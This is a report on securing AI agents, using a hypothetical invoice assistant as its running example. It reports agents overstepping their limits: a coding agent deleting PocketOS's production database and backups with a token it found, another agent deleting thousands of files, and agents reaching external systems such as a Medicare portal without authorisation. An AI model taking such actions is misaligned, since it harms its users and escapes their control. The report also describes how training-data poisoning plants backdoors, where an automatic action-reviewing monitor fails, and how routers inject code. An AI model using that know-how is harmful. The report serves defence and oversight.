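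People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. When Claude Code presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual requests. Some of these rejections will have been about taste rather than safety, but they show that users read the plans. The invoice assistant could show the clerk one list of the day's payments, with any new accounts at the top, instead of 40 separate prompts.

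The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals may create an "illusion of oversight" when users passively click through them. It adds that reviewing every output becomes impractical when several agents work in parallel and influence one another.

### How many harmful actions get through

A company can estimate what its reviewers will miss. Let N be the number of actions the agent proposes per day, h the share that are harmful, s the share of harmful actions that the software sends to a reviewer, e the share of requests the reviewer examines, and c the chance that the reviewer recognises a harmful request after examining it. If the reviewer approves everything else, the expected number of harmful actions that go ahead each day is

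```
N × h × (1 − s × e × c)
```

Suppose the invoice assistant proposes 200 actions a day, and one in 1,000 is harmful. That makes 50 harmful actions in a year of 250 working days. Suppose also that the clerk has an hour a day to examine proposed actions, and that a proper examination takes three minutes and catches 90% of the harmful ones.

| | Clerk receives every request | Clerk receives only the riskiest tenth |
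|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 200 | 20 |
| Time needed to examine them all | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| Share the clerk examines | 10% | 100% |
| Harmful actions the software sends to the clerk | 50 a year | 45 a year |
| Harmful actions that go ahead | 45.5 a year | 9.5 a year |

The second column assumes that the software sends 90% of the harmful actions to the clerk. Even if it sent only half of them, 27.5 harmful actions would go ahead each year, far fewer than the 45.5 in the first column. The first column may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the clerk chooses requests at random, whereas an experienced clerk would look at the suspicious ones first.

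### Automatic approval

Anthropic's replacement for most prompts, called auto mode, has a second model review the agent's actions. Actions that only read files go ahead without review, and so do edits inside the project folder. For riskier actions:

1. The software gives the reviewing model the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive, and the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain injected instructions.
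2. The model makes a quick decision and tends towards blocking.
3. If it blocks the action, it reconsiders the same information more carefully.
4. If the action is still blocked, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks a person.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Testers had approved 800 of those, and they refused only six commands that auto mode had allowed. Using both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, barely more than auto mode alone.

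Auto mode did worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude Code had attempted in real use. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

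Leaving out tool results protects the reviewer from hostile text, but it also removes evidence. If the clerk asks the invoice assistant to pay a supplier without giving an account number, the reviewing model can't tell whether the number on the payment came from the verified record or from a fraudulent email. Ordinary software that compares the payment's account number with the verified record would do this check better.

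The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having several agents approve moderate-risk actions, and adding a human approver for high-risk ones. Using several agents provides less protection if they run on the same model or read the same email, because one deception could fool them all.

### Isolation, rate limits and logs

Isolation means running an agent where it can reach only certain systems, so that a wrong action has limited effect even if nobody stops it. A company might start by giving the invoice assistant a test environment with copies of old invoices and a payment queue that isn't connected to a bank, so nobody loses money if the assistant empties the queue. The test environment must not contain credentials for the real system, or the agent may use them.

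An outbound allow-list specifies the network addresses that the agent's software may contact. The invoice assistant needs only the mail service and the accounts system, so the network can block everything else. This would stop the assistant from sending supplier records to an unknown website, but not from emailing them to a stranger. An approved service can also pass data on, as Microsoft Teams did in EchoLeak.

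Anthropic describes its own sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Isolation is easier to maintain for an invoice assistant, which needs the same few services every day, than for a coding agent.

Rate limits restrict how much an agent can do in a given time. The agencies recommend them as a way to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt attacks. For payments, a daily limit gives the company a simple upper bound:

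```
maximum loss = daily limit × days until someone notices
```

If the limit is $5,000 a day and a fraud goes unnoticed for 15 working days, the company could lose $75,000. It can reduce this figure by lowering the limit or checking its accounts more often, but a rate limit does not help when a single action causes the whole loss.

Logs determine how quickly a company notices a problem and whether it can trace the cause. The host and the connected services should write them, not the agent. For each payment, the log should record the clerk's request, the emails and records the assistant read, the exact tool call, and what the approval screen displayed. Without a record of the approval screen, an investigator can't tell whether the clerk ignored a warning or never saw one.

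More logging doesn't necessarily improve oversight. The agencies caution that agents' logs can be very large and repetitive, and that a tool may do some of its work where the company doesn't monitor it. In one of their examples, several agents jointly approve a payment in error, and fragmented logs make it hard to tell which agent caused the mistake. If each request had its own number, and every agent and service recorded it, the sequence of events would be easier to reconstruct.

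### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS provides software to car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which its customers were using, and the backups stored with it. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that this took nine seconds. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing.

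The database was hosted by Railway. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, explains that the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to send a deletion request to Railway's programming interface. The token was valid, so Railway carried out the request. People who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the programming interface deleted data immediately and offered no way to undo it.

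Railway later recovered all the data. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the interface would also be reversible for 48 hours. Tom's Hardware reported that the company was reconsidering how finely customers could restrict their tokens.

Several safeguards would have changed the outcome:

| Safeguard | Effect in this case |
|---|---|
| A token limited to the staging environment | Railway would have refused the request |
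| A 48-hour delay before permanent deletion | PocketOS could have restored the database itself |
| Backups under a separate account | PocketOS would have lost only the changes since its last backup |
| A limit on requests per minute | None, because the agent needed only one request |

The restricted token would have prevented the deletion, and credentials that expired quickly might have too. But both depend on the company finding every credential an agent could reach, and PocketOS had overlooked one. Delayed deletion would have limited the loss no matter how the agent got access, which makes it the most dependable safeguard in the table.

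In TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blames "systemic failures" rather than a single mistaken command. This seems right. The agent should not have used a credential it happened to find, but the token's broad access and the lack of an undo period turned its error into the loss of the database and its backups.

### Backups that the agent can't reach

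A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. In September 2026, a developer reported asking a Claude Code agent to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the agent followed links from the copies and deleted about 48,000 originals in under two minutes. The developer used Git, which keeps earlier versions of files, but the agent deleted those versions too. Git could still list thousands of file names but not recover their contents. The story comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it is less certain than the PocketOS case.

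Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code destroyed a live system containing years of course data while Alexey Grigorev was using it to update a website. A setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the software to misidentify what was safe to delete. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata, Grigorev recalls that Claude had advised him to keep two projects' infrastructure separate, but he combined them to save a little money. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the database. Before it was fully restored, he turned on deletion protection and set up additional backups.

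PocketOS and Grigorev both recovered their data with help from their hosting companies, but customers can't count on such help. A company can test its own recovery process by restoring last week's backup to an empty system and timing the restore.

If the invoice assistant starts changing supplier records wrongly, the company could respond as follows:

1. Revoke the assistant's credentials at the mail service and the accounts system. Closing the assistant isn't enough, because an attacker may have copied a token.
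2. Hold all payments that the assistant has prepared but nobody has released.
3. Use the logs to find the first wrong change and what the assistant had read before it.
4. Restore the affected records from an earlier version. Restoring the whole database would also erase correct changes that staff have made since.
5. Delete any false notes from the assistant's memory before giving it new credentials. Otherwise it may repeat the error.

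The company can't undo everything this way. It can't recall a confidential email, and the bank may be unable to recover a payment. For some of these actions, the company can create an undo period like Railway's by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes and payments to new accounts for a day. This helps only if someone checks them during the delay.

### Does checking cancel the benefit of delegation?

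Companies use agents to save people time, but approving the agents' actions uses up some of the time saved. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that with frequent approvals, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one customer describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. and finding three proposed code changes in the morning. Anthropic also reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes than others, although they may have been more productive before they adopted it.

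The time spent on checking depends on how many actions need it. Suppose the invoice assistant saves a clerk eight minutes per invoice. A three-minute check of every payment would reduce the saving to five minutes. If only one payment in ten needs that check, and one in 100 needs a ten-minute telephone call, checking takes an average of 24 seconds per invoice, and the company keeps 95% of the time saved.

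Isolation and recovery reduce the need for human approval, because a company doesn't have to approve actions it can easily undo. The assistant can sort emails and save drafts without interrupting anyone. These safeguards cost money to set up and maintain, but they don't need a clerk's attention each time the assistant acts. The agencies advise companies to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature.

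The objection is strongest when checking the work takes about as long as doing it. To verify the assistant's summary of a supplier's complaint, a clerk has to read the complaint, and could then write the summary in a few more minutes. If a mistake would be expensive, the company gains little by delegating the task.

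## Models, hosts and add-ons that have not been secured

A clerk's approval and a daily payment limit don't stop a model provider from leaking a company's supplier list. Calling a model "unsecured" can express doubt about the model itself, the servers that run it or the software attached to it, and each doubt needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Effect of running the model on the company's own computers |
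|---|---|---|
| The model yields to hostile input | Injection tests of the same model and version | None |
| Someone tampered with its weights or training data | Records of where the file and the data came from | Prevents a later swap, but not tampering before the download |
| Its host may expose or alter traffic | Tests that trace where prompts go | Removes the outside host, but makes the company the host |
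| It may exceed its task with no attacker present | Tests on ordinary work, and records of incidents | None |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds. A company can be well protected in one area and badly exposed in another. For example, it might choose a model that resists nearly all injected instructions, then buy access to it from a reseller who keeps a copy of every prompt.

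### Open weights and local hosting

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, so anyone can download and run it. Some companies consider such models safer because company data can stay on site, and others consider them riskier because nobody supervises their use. Neither reason is enough to tell whether a particular model is secured.

Local hosting has advantages. ZURB's *your vendors are uploading more than you think* describes how Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, investigated an attack on its systems in 2026. It first tried models hosted by other companies, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model on its own hardware, which also kept the credentials in the evidence inside the company.

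A model that follows malicious instructions in emails will do so whichever server it runs on. *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared this weakness in open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and in American models. Agents based on R1-0528, the most resistant DeepSeek model tested, were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials.

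CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in how American models compare with Chinese ones. Its result covers models from 2025, and DeepSeek has released newer ones since. The result does not establish a rule about Chinese models or open weights, because Nvidia, an American company, had the worst injection result in Gray Swan's recent tracker. A company should look for results on the exact version it plans to use.

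Open weights let attackers practise without the developer noticing. But they also let independent researchers test the model thoroughly, so the company may learn more about the model's weaknesses than it could about a closed model's.

### Backdoors and poisoned training data

Injection tests can't rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour. A backdoored invoice assistant might process thousands of invoices correctly but substitute a fraudster's account number whenever an invoice contains a certain phrase.

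Developers train large models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned samples for a large model as for a small one. Researchers had assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison. The study's team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

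1. The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models received more training text, as is usual.
2. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. Each contained some ordinary writing, the trigger and then gibberish.
3. They repeated each combination three times, which produced 72 models in total.
4. They gave the finished models 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and measured how much less predictable the output became when the trigger was present.

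With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and the models produced gibberish after the trigger but normal text otherwise. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training text was

```
250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%
```

For the smallest model, the share was about 0.0035%, more than 20 times as high, but the attack was about equally effective.

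The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. They taught a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

This matters to a company that fine-tunes a model on its old emails, because strangers wrote many of them and could have included poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues didn't test this situation, but the company could avoid the risk by training only on text that its own staff wrote or checked.

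The study doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a commercial agent steal data. Its main backdoor only made models produce gibberish, and the researchers didn't test one that makes an agent take harmful actions, which may need more examples. The largest model tested was also small by current standards. Developers filter their training data, so an attacker can't be sure that any given page will get through.

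It is also unclear whether such a backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. They call earlier research on this question inconclusive. A 2024 study suggested that gibberish backdoors survive later training, but it used models with at most 7 billion weights. Another study found that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but those backdoors had not been inserted during the first stage of training.

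A company can't reliably find a backdoor by testing the model on its own invoices. If the trigger is a random string of ten letters, there are 26^10 (about 141 trillion) possibilities. Testers may not even notice when they come close, because the backdoored models in the study mostly behaved normally when the input contained a string similar to the trigger.

Checking each payment against the verified supplier record would still catch the fraudster's account, whatever caused the model's error.

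### What a signature on a model file proves

Loading a downloaded model can also run malicious code on the computer. Some file formats, including Python's pickle format, can contain program code as well as weights. That code may run as soon as the file is opened, with all the access of the person who opened it. Safer formats such as safetensors store the weights without executable code.

A publisher can sign a model file so that customers can detect changes to it:

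1. The publisher's software calculates a fingerprint of the file, a short value that changes if even one weight changes.
2. The publisher signs the fingerprint with a secret key.
3. The customer's software calculates the fingerprint of the downloaded file and checks it against the signature, using a public key that matches the secret one.

A valid signature shows that a model file has not changed since the holder of the key signed it. This protects a company if someone breaks into a download site and replaces the model. The company still has to know whose key it is, because a criminal can publish a modified model under a similar name and sign it with a valid key of their own.

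A model's signature can't prove that the training data was clean, that the file is in a safe format, or that the model resists injection. If a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned documents, any resulting backdoor is already in the weights when the developer signs them.

Customers of a hosted model can check even less, since they never receive the model's file. They send text to a web address, receive text back, and have to trust the host about which model produced it.

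### Two million prompts with planted secrets

HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, led a test of what happens to prompts after customers send them to AI services. From July to November 2026, his team sent nearly two million prompts, each containing a unique secret, such as a private web address or a credential for a test account at Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

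According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, researchers sent each secret in only one request to one provider. No legitimate system had a reason to use the credentials, so any attempt to use one showed which request had leaked. The researchers also sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers to find out which routes were responsible.

Most of the findings involved companies between the customer and the model's developer. These include hosting providers, which run other companies' models on their own servers, and resellers, which pass requests on, often at a lower price. A router such as OpenRouter gives customers access to hundreds of models through one account and can choose the provider for each request.

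The most serious finding was evidence that attackers had compromised at least three hosting providers. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that in the worst case, the attackers stole a couple of hundred AWS keys, tried some within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests. Because the provider had rejected some of the stolen prompts before any model ran, Moore concluded that the attackers were copying data where it entered the provider's systems.

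Several resellers could also read and keep customers' prompts through the marketplace's normal logging features.

The third problem was that providers appeared to ignore privacy settings or their own policies. Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened secret web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. They did so for about two-thirds of prompts marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention". Some of these prompts had gone to American hosts that resold the laboratory's models.

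Automated software may have opened many of those addresses, so the figures don't show how often people read the prompts. Other cases are harder to attribute to automated software. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes one link that someone in China opened 24 days after the researchers sent it, and that several devices opened later. According to Cybernews, another link appeared in a Chinese company's internal chat.

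The test establishes that prompts leaked, because the secrets they contained existed nowhere else. It doesn't show that all AI providers leak prompts, or how likely a company's own provider is to do so. Dividing the number of stolen keys by two million would be misleading, because many prompts contained a web address instead of a key, and a thief could copy a prompt without using what it contained.

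### Three ways that hosts lost control of prompts

OpenRouter responded by removing three providers and suspending the zero-retention status of 125 endpoints, the addresses that receive requests for particular models. It said that nobody had breached its own systems. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named the three providers. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* identify them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. Both of those reports rely on the technology site BleepingComputer, so they aren't independent, but all three companies have disclosed problems of their own.

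| Provider | What it disclosed | Would a working ban on storing prompts have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An outsider downloaded stored samples of prompts from June and July | Yes, because there would have been nothing to download |
| Phala | An attacker compromised a server that was processing requests on 21–22 October, and possibly until 8 November | Probably not, because a server has to read a request to answer it |
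| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests to the Chinese developer MiniMax between 28 May and 11 November | Only if MiniMax had followed the same rule |

These may not be the three compromised hosts in Dragos's findings, since Novita describes a routing mistake rather than a break-in.

OpenRouter defines zero data retention as no routine storage of prompts or responses after processing, with an exception for suspected child sexual abuse material. Even if a provider honours this promise, an intruder could still copy a prompt as it arrives. Moore adds that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop", so a second company that receives the prompt may not follow the setting.

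An invoice assistant can avoid part of this risk because its model doesn't need to see credentials. The company can also use software to remove anything that looks like a password or key from a prompt before sending it. But suppliers' prices and bank details don't look like keys, and the assistant needs them to do its work. Moore recommends that organisations run models on their own infrastructure where possible, or otherwise deal directly with a major provider.

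### Hosts that alter replies

A router can change text as well as read it. *Your Agent Is Mine*, an April 2026 study led by researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined 28 paid and 400 free routers, according to VPNCentral's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data*. Some routers inserted malicious code into replies, and others stole credentials or emptied a test cryptocurrency wallet.

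Seventeen of the free routers, about 4%, used AWS credentials that the researchers had planted. A company buying from an established provider faces a lower risk than one using a free router, but a short trial may not reveal a malicious router. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that one router began altering instructions only after 50 requests, and that another targeted sessions in which the agent ran commands without a person's approval.

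Suppose the invoice assistant's model correctly proposes a payment to Marlow Paper, but a router replaces the account number on the way back. The company's host software receives what looks like a normal tool call and runs it. Training the model to resist injection can't prevent this, because the number is changed after the model replies. Checking the account number against the verified supplier record can still catch the change, provided the company's own software does the check after the reply arrives.

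A reseller can also provide a different model from the one the customer ordered. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports on an underground service that claims to sell access to Anthropic's models for 5% to 15% of the official price. Researchers at the identity company Okta found that the service advertised that it used free credits from a pool of cloud accounts, and a configuration error revealed 872 active users. Okta warned that such services can read every prompt and may substitute a cheaper model. After such a substitution, a company that chose Claude because prompt injections rarely succeed against it would not know how well its agent resists attacks.

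### When the company is the host

Running a model in-house removes these intermediaries, but the company then has to secure the servers itself. UpGuard (2025) found users' prompts exposed to the internet on poorly secured servers running llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models. UpGuard judged the overall risk low because few such servers were online.

Attackers have since shown more interest in gateways. A gateway is software that a company runs between its applications and its model providers, often so that many applications can share one set of provider accounts. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on decoy servers that its researchers set up. Attackers tried to exploit two kinds of flaw in the MCP features of LiteLLM, a popular gateway. One could let them in without valid credentials, and the other could let them run their own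 commands on the server.

In a case study from August, Microsoft (2026) describes the compromise of a LiteLLM gateway and attacks on RAGFlow and Kestra, two other programs that companies use to build AI systems. In RAGFlow, the attackers aimed to intercept credentials for model providers as customers entered them. In Kestra, they collected data and installed software that mined cryptocurrency at the victim's expense. An attacker who takes over a gateway may reach every service whose credentials the gateway holds, so one break-in can affect many applications.

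Some attackers have automated the search for such systems. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* summarises an Amazon report on a campaign that ran from 3 October to 5 November 2026. The attackers used AI agents to find exposed gateways and other AI applications, steal their keys and check that the keys worked. They used the stolen keys to pay for the models that ran the agents.

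Amazon learned this because the agents sent its decoy servers requests containing records of their own work. The records listed hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautions that the attackers didn't necessarily breach all of them. A company with an experienced security team may still be safer hosting its own model, but one that would leave a gateway exposed to the internet is probably better off with a major provider.

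### Malicious connectors and packages

An add-on can undo a company's work to secure its model and host. For instance, a malicious mailbox connector could forward every invoice to a criminal while still giving the assistant the messages it requested. The model wouldn't receive any hostile text, and the clerk using the assistant would see correct results.

The Frontier Model Forum points out that a compromised tool can run harmful code and can also return text that misleads the model. A sandbox around the tool may contain the code, but the tool's results still have to reach the model to be useful.

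In 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a collection of free software tools that programmers use to build their projects. Once installed, the malicious software searched the developer's computer for AI assistants and prompted them to find credentials. According to Safety's *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, a second phase of the attack made victims' private code repositories public.

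The AI part of the attack often failed. Its success depended partly on whether the developer had installed Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, and the models didn't respond the same way every time. The attack as a whole was still very successful, according to Safety, which sells protection against malicious packages. A malicious program on a company computer can use an AI assistant with broad access to search that computer, even if the assistant has no flaw.

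Malicious code can also enter through software that a trusted add-on depends on. Help Net Security describes an attack on an AI router in which the attackers used dependency confusion, which tricks a system into installing their package instead of the intended one. Their code could access every request and response on the affected systems. The router's customers had not chosen this package and probably didn't know the router needed it.

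Some AI developers reduce the risk by keeping directories of connectors they have vetted. Users can usually add others, and the Forum suggests testing these in a sandbox before giving them access to real data. Vetting covers only the version the reviewers examined, so a company should also control when its connectors update. It can keep the invoice assistant on a fixed version of the mailbox connector and test each new version on old emails before switching to it. Testing also delays security fixes, so it has to be quick.

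### Agents that exceed their task without an attacker

An agent can do something that nobody asked for even if its model and connectors have not been compromised. In 2026, agents run by AI developers reached external systems without authorisation, including the online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

A coding agent deleted PocketOS's database using a credential it had come across, and no attacker had told it to. Together AI said that an AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, which an outsider then used to download stored prompts.

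The Frontier Model Forum describes the underlying problem as an agent trying to fulfil a harmless request in a way the user didn't intend. Suppose a clerk asks the invoice assistant to complete a payment today, but the supplier's record has no account number. The assistant finds a password for the supplier's website in an old email, signs in and copies the number. The supplier gets paid, but the assistant has entered another company's system without permission.

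Injection tests measure whether an agent resists a stranger's instructions, so they miss cases like this one, where it takes the clerk's own request too far. A model with a perfect injection score could still sign in to the supplier's website. Testing for overreach means giving the agent ordinary tasks that it can't complete with its authorised access and seeing whether it stops and asks. The Forum notes that the field still needs standard tests of how reliably agents handle sensitive tasks when nobody is attacking them.

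Even a low rate of overreach can matter, because the assistant can overreach in any action. Suppose it takes 200 actions a day for 250 days a year and exceeds its task once in 10,000 actions. Suppose it also receives 100 hostile emails a year and obeys 1% of them. On average, it would exceed its task five times a year and obey one hostile email.

| Cause | Opportunities a year | Failure rate | Expected failures a year |
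|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach | 50,000 | 0.01% | 5 |
| Injection | 100 | 1% | 1 |

These rates are invented. A hostile email will usually do more harm than an accidental overreach because a criminal chose its goal. A company can start to measure its own rate of overreach by logging every request that the mail service or accounts system refuses. If the assistant repeatedly tries to open records outside its task, the company will know before anything goes wrong.

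### What suppliers and companies each have to secure

The Frontier Model Forum calls agent security a "shared responsibility" and divides it among five groups. Model developers should anticipate how customers will use their models, assess the risks, and keep working on defences against prompt injection and false memories. Deployers, which provide agents to users, should isolate the agents, restrict their access, monitor them, validate their inputs and outputs, and keep logs where appropriate. Users decide what to use an agent for and which permissions to grant it.

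The other two groups have less clear responsibilities. The Forum defines tool providers but assigns them no specific duties, and it notes that outside parties such as online merchants may be able to detect how much authority an agent has. Its list has no separate category for the hosts and routers in Dragos's test, although they can read every prompt and change every reply. AI developers fund and run the Forum, which may help explain why many of its concrete precautions fall to their customers.

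The division still broadly makes sense because each group controls different things. Only the developer can retrain the model, and only the company knows which payments are normal. The table extends the Forum's approach to cover the weaknesses these incidents revealed.

| Weakness | What the supplier must do | What stays with the company |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile input | Train and test each version of the model, and publish the results | Limit what a misled agent can do, and test again after updates |
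| Tampering | Screen training data and sign model files | Check signatures, use safe file formats and control its own fine-tuning data |
| Hosting | Secure its servers, honour privacy settings and disclose where it forwards requests | Choose the route, keep credentials out of prompts and test for leaks |
| Add-ons | Protect the release process and report compromised versions | Vet connectors and control when they update |
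| Overreach | Test the model on ordinary tasks and disclose incidents | Restrict its access, record refused requests and keep backups |

A small company can't inspect a host's servers, but it can copy Dragos's method by putting a unique fake credential in a few of the invoice assistant's prompts and setting an alert for any attempt to use it. An alert would show that the prompt had leaked, although the absence of an alert wouldn't prove that the route was safe. OpenRouter has adopted similar tests to check where its providers send requests.

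The company also needs an up-to-date list of every connector and its version, and of every organisation that handles the assistant's prompts, including any its provider uses. When Together AI, Phala and Novita disclosed their problems, customers who had let a router choose their provider had first to find out whether their prompts had gone to those companies. Customers with good records could start replacing exposed credentials immediately.

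## Which systems should not be delegated to an AI agent

However carefully a company chooses its model, limits its permissions and checks its work, some risk remains. This hardly matters if an agent occasionally misfiles an email, but it matters a great deal if the agent controls the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. The argument for keeping agents away from certain systems runs as follows:

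1. Some risk remains that an attacker or an error will misdirect an agent.
2. The agent's access to a system turns misdirection into harm.
3. For some systems, a single failure is intolerable or irreversible.
4. No available safeguard brings the risk for those systems down to a tolerable level.
5. Organisations should therefore not delegate those systems to an agent.

David C of the NCSC writes that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk from prompt injection, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". He doesn't name any such systems, and by writing "may" he leaves the decision to the organisation.

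### Testing the premises

There is good evidence that some risk remains. Even the best models follow a small share of injected instructions, and agents sometimes exceed their task with no attacker present. But this alone is a weak reason to keep agents out of a system, because every component of every system can fail. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners abroad, accepts that no precautions reduce risk to zero and that incidents are inevitable.

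Whether misdirecting an agent causes harm depends on what its access allows it to do. David C suggests imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools and asking what the worst result would be. By this test, an agent that can delete a customer database is dangerous, but one that can only count the customers is not. The test therefore gives grounds for withholding particular actions on a system, but not the whole system.

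The premise about intolerable failures needs a number. If any chance of failure were too much, nobody could run a chemical plant, with or without AI. A more workable version sets a maximum yearly probability of disaster, T. Suppose an agent takes n important actions a year, gets each one disastrously wrong with probability p, and has an independent safeguard that misses such errors with probability m. When the risk is small, it is tolerable if

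```
n × p × m ≤ T
```

The main question is whether any safeguard makes m small enough. Suppose a plant's owner will tolerate one disaster in 10,000 years, and an agent makes ten control decisions a day, or 3,650 a year.

| | No safeguard | Safeguard that misses 1 error in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tolerable error rate per decision | 1 in 36.5 million | 1 in 36,500 |
| Error-free tests needed to show this with 95% confidence | About 110 million | About 110,000 |

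The last row uses the rule that it takes about 3/p tests without a failure to show that the error rate is below p. The plant's figures are invented, but they show how much an independent safeguard reduces the evidence an owner needs. If the same agent also controlled the safeguard, one mistake could defeat both the plant's controls and the safeguard, and m would rise towards 1. Even an owner who accepts an agent as the plant's controller therefore has a strong reason to keep it out of the shutdown system.

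Even 110 million error-free tests on ordinary inputs wouldn't establish the agent's error rate under attack.

The argument also works only if the alternative is safer, a premise missing from the list. Without an agent, people or older software do the work, and they make mistakes too.

### What security agencies advise

The most restrictive official advice on agents comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes intelligence partners, who published it on 1 May 2026. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to grant them "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems".

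CISA's (2026) summary announcing the guidance repeated the warning about access but left out the limit to low-risk tasks. The guidance is also less strict in places. It recommends human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records, yet an agent limited to low-risk tasks would do neither. The limit could be read as the default, and the approvals as protection for organisations that go further. The agencies acknowledge that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

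They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may carry less risk. For example, a company could have suppliers enter their invoices in a web form with fixed fields. Ordinary software could then match most invoices to purchase orders, and no model would need to read the suppliers' emails.

In December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in total, concluded that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the computers that control physical processes such as power and water supply. "Safety" here means the physical safety of people and property. The agencies' reason is that the models are unreliable, including their tendency to invent plausible but false information.

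The same agencies distinguish language models from the predictive models that plants use to detect faults in equipment. Predictive models typically run close to the machinery, while language models typically run on the business network, sometimes with data exported from the plant. The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no standing connection back in. For a generator, this could work as follows:

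1. The control network copies temperature and vibration readings to an intermediate server.
2. A one-way link passes them to the business network.
3. An AI system there predicts that a part will fail within 30 days.
4. An engineer checks the part with a separate sensor and decides whether to replace it.

An attacker who misleads the AI system can make it give bad advice, but can't use its connection to change the generator's settings. The agencies' fictional example of generator maintenance lists one risk, that the company replaces equipment too early. Replacing equipment too late could be worse. If staff stop their own inspections because the system usually finds faults, nobody will notice a fault it misses.

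For systems that do control equipment, the agencies want a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. This works only if operators still know how to run the plant by hand, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode those skills. Their advice is voluntary.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI in critical infrastructure but doesn't ban it. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, and meet requirements for data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity.

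The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses listed in the Act, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

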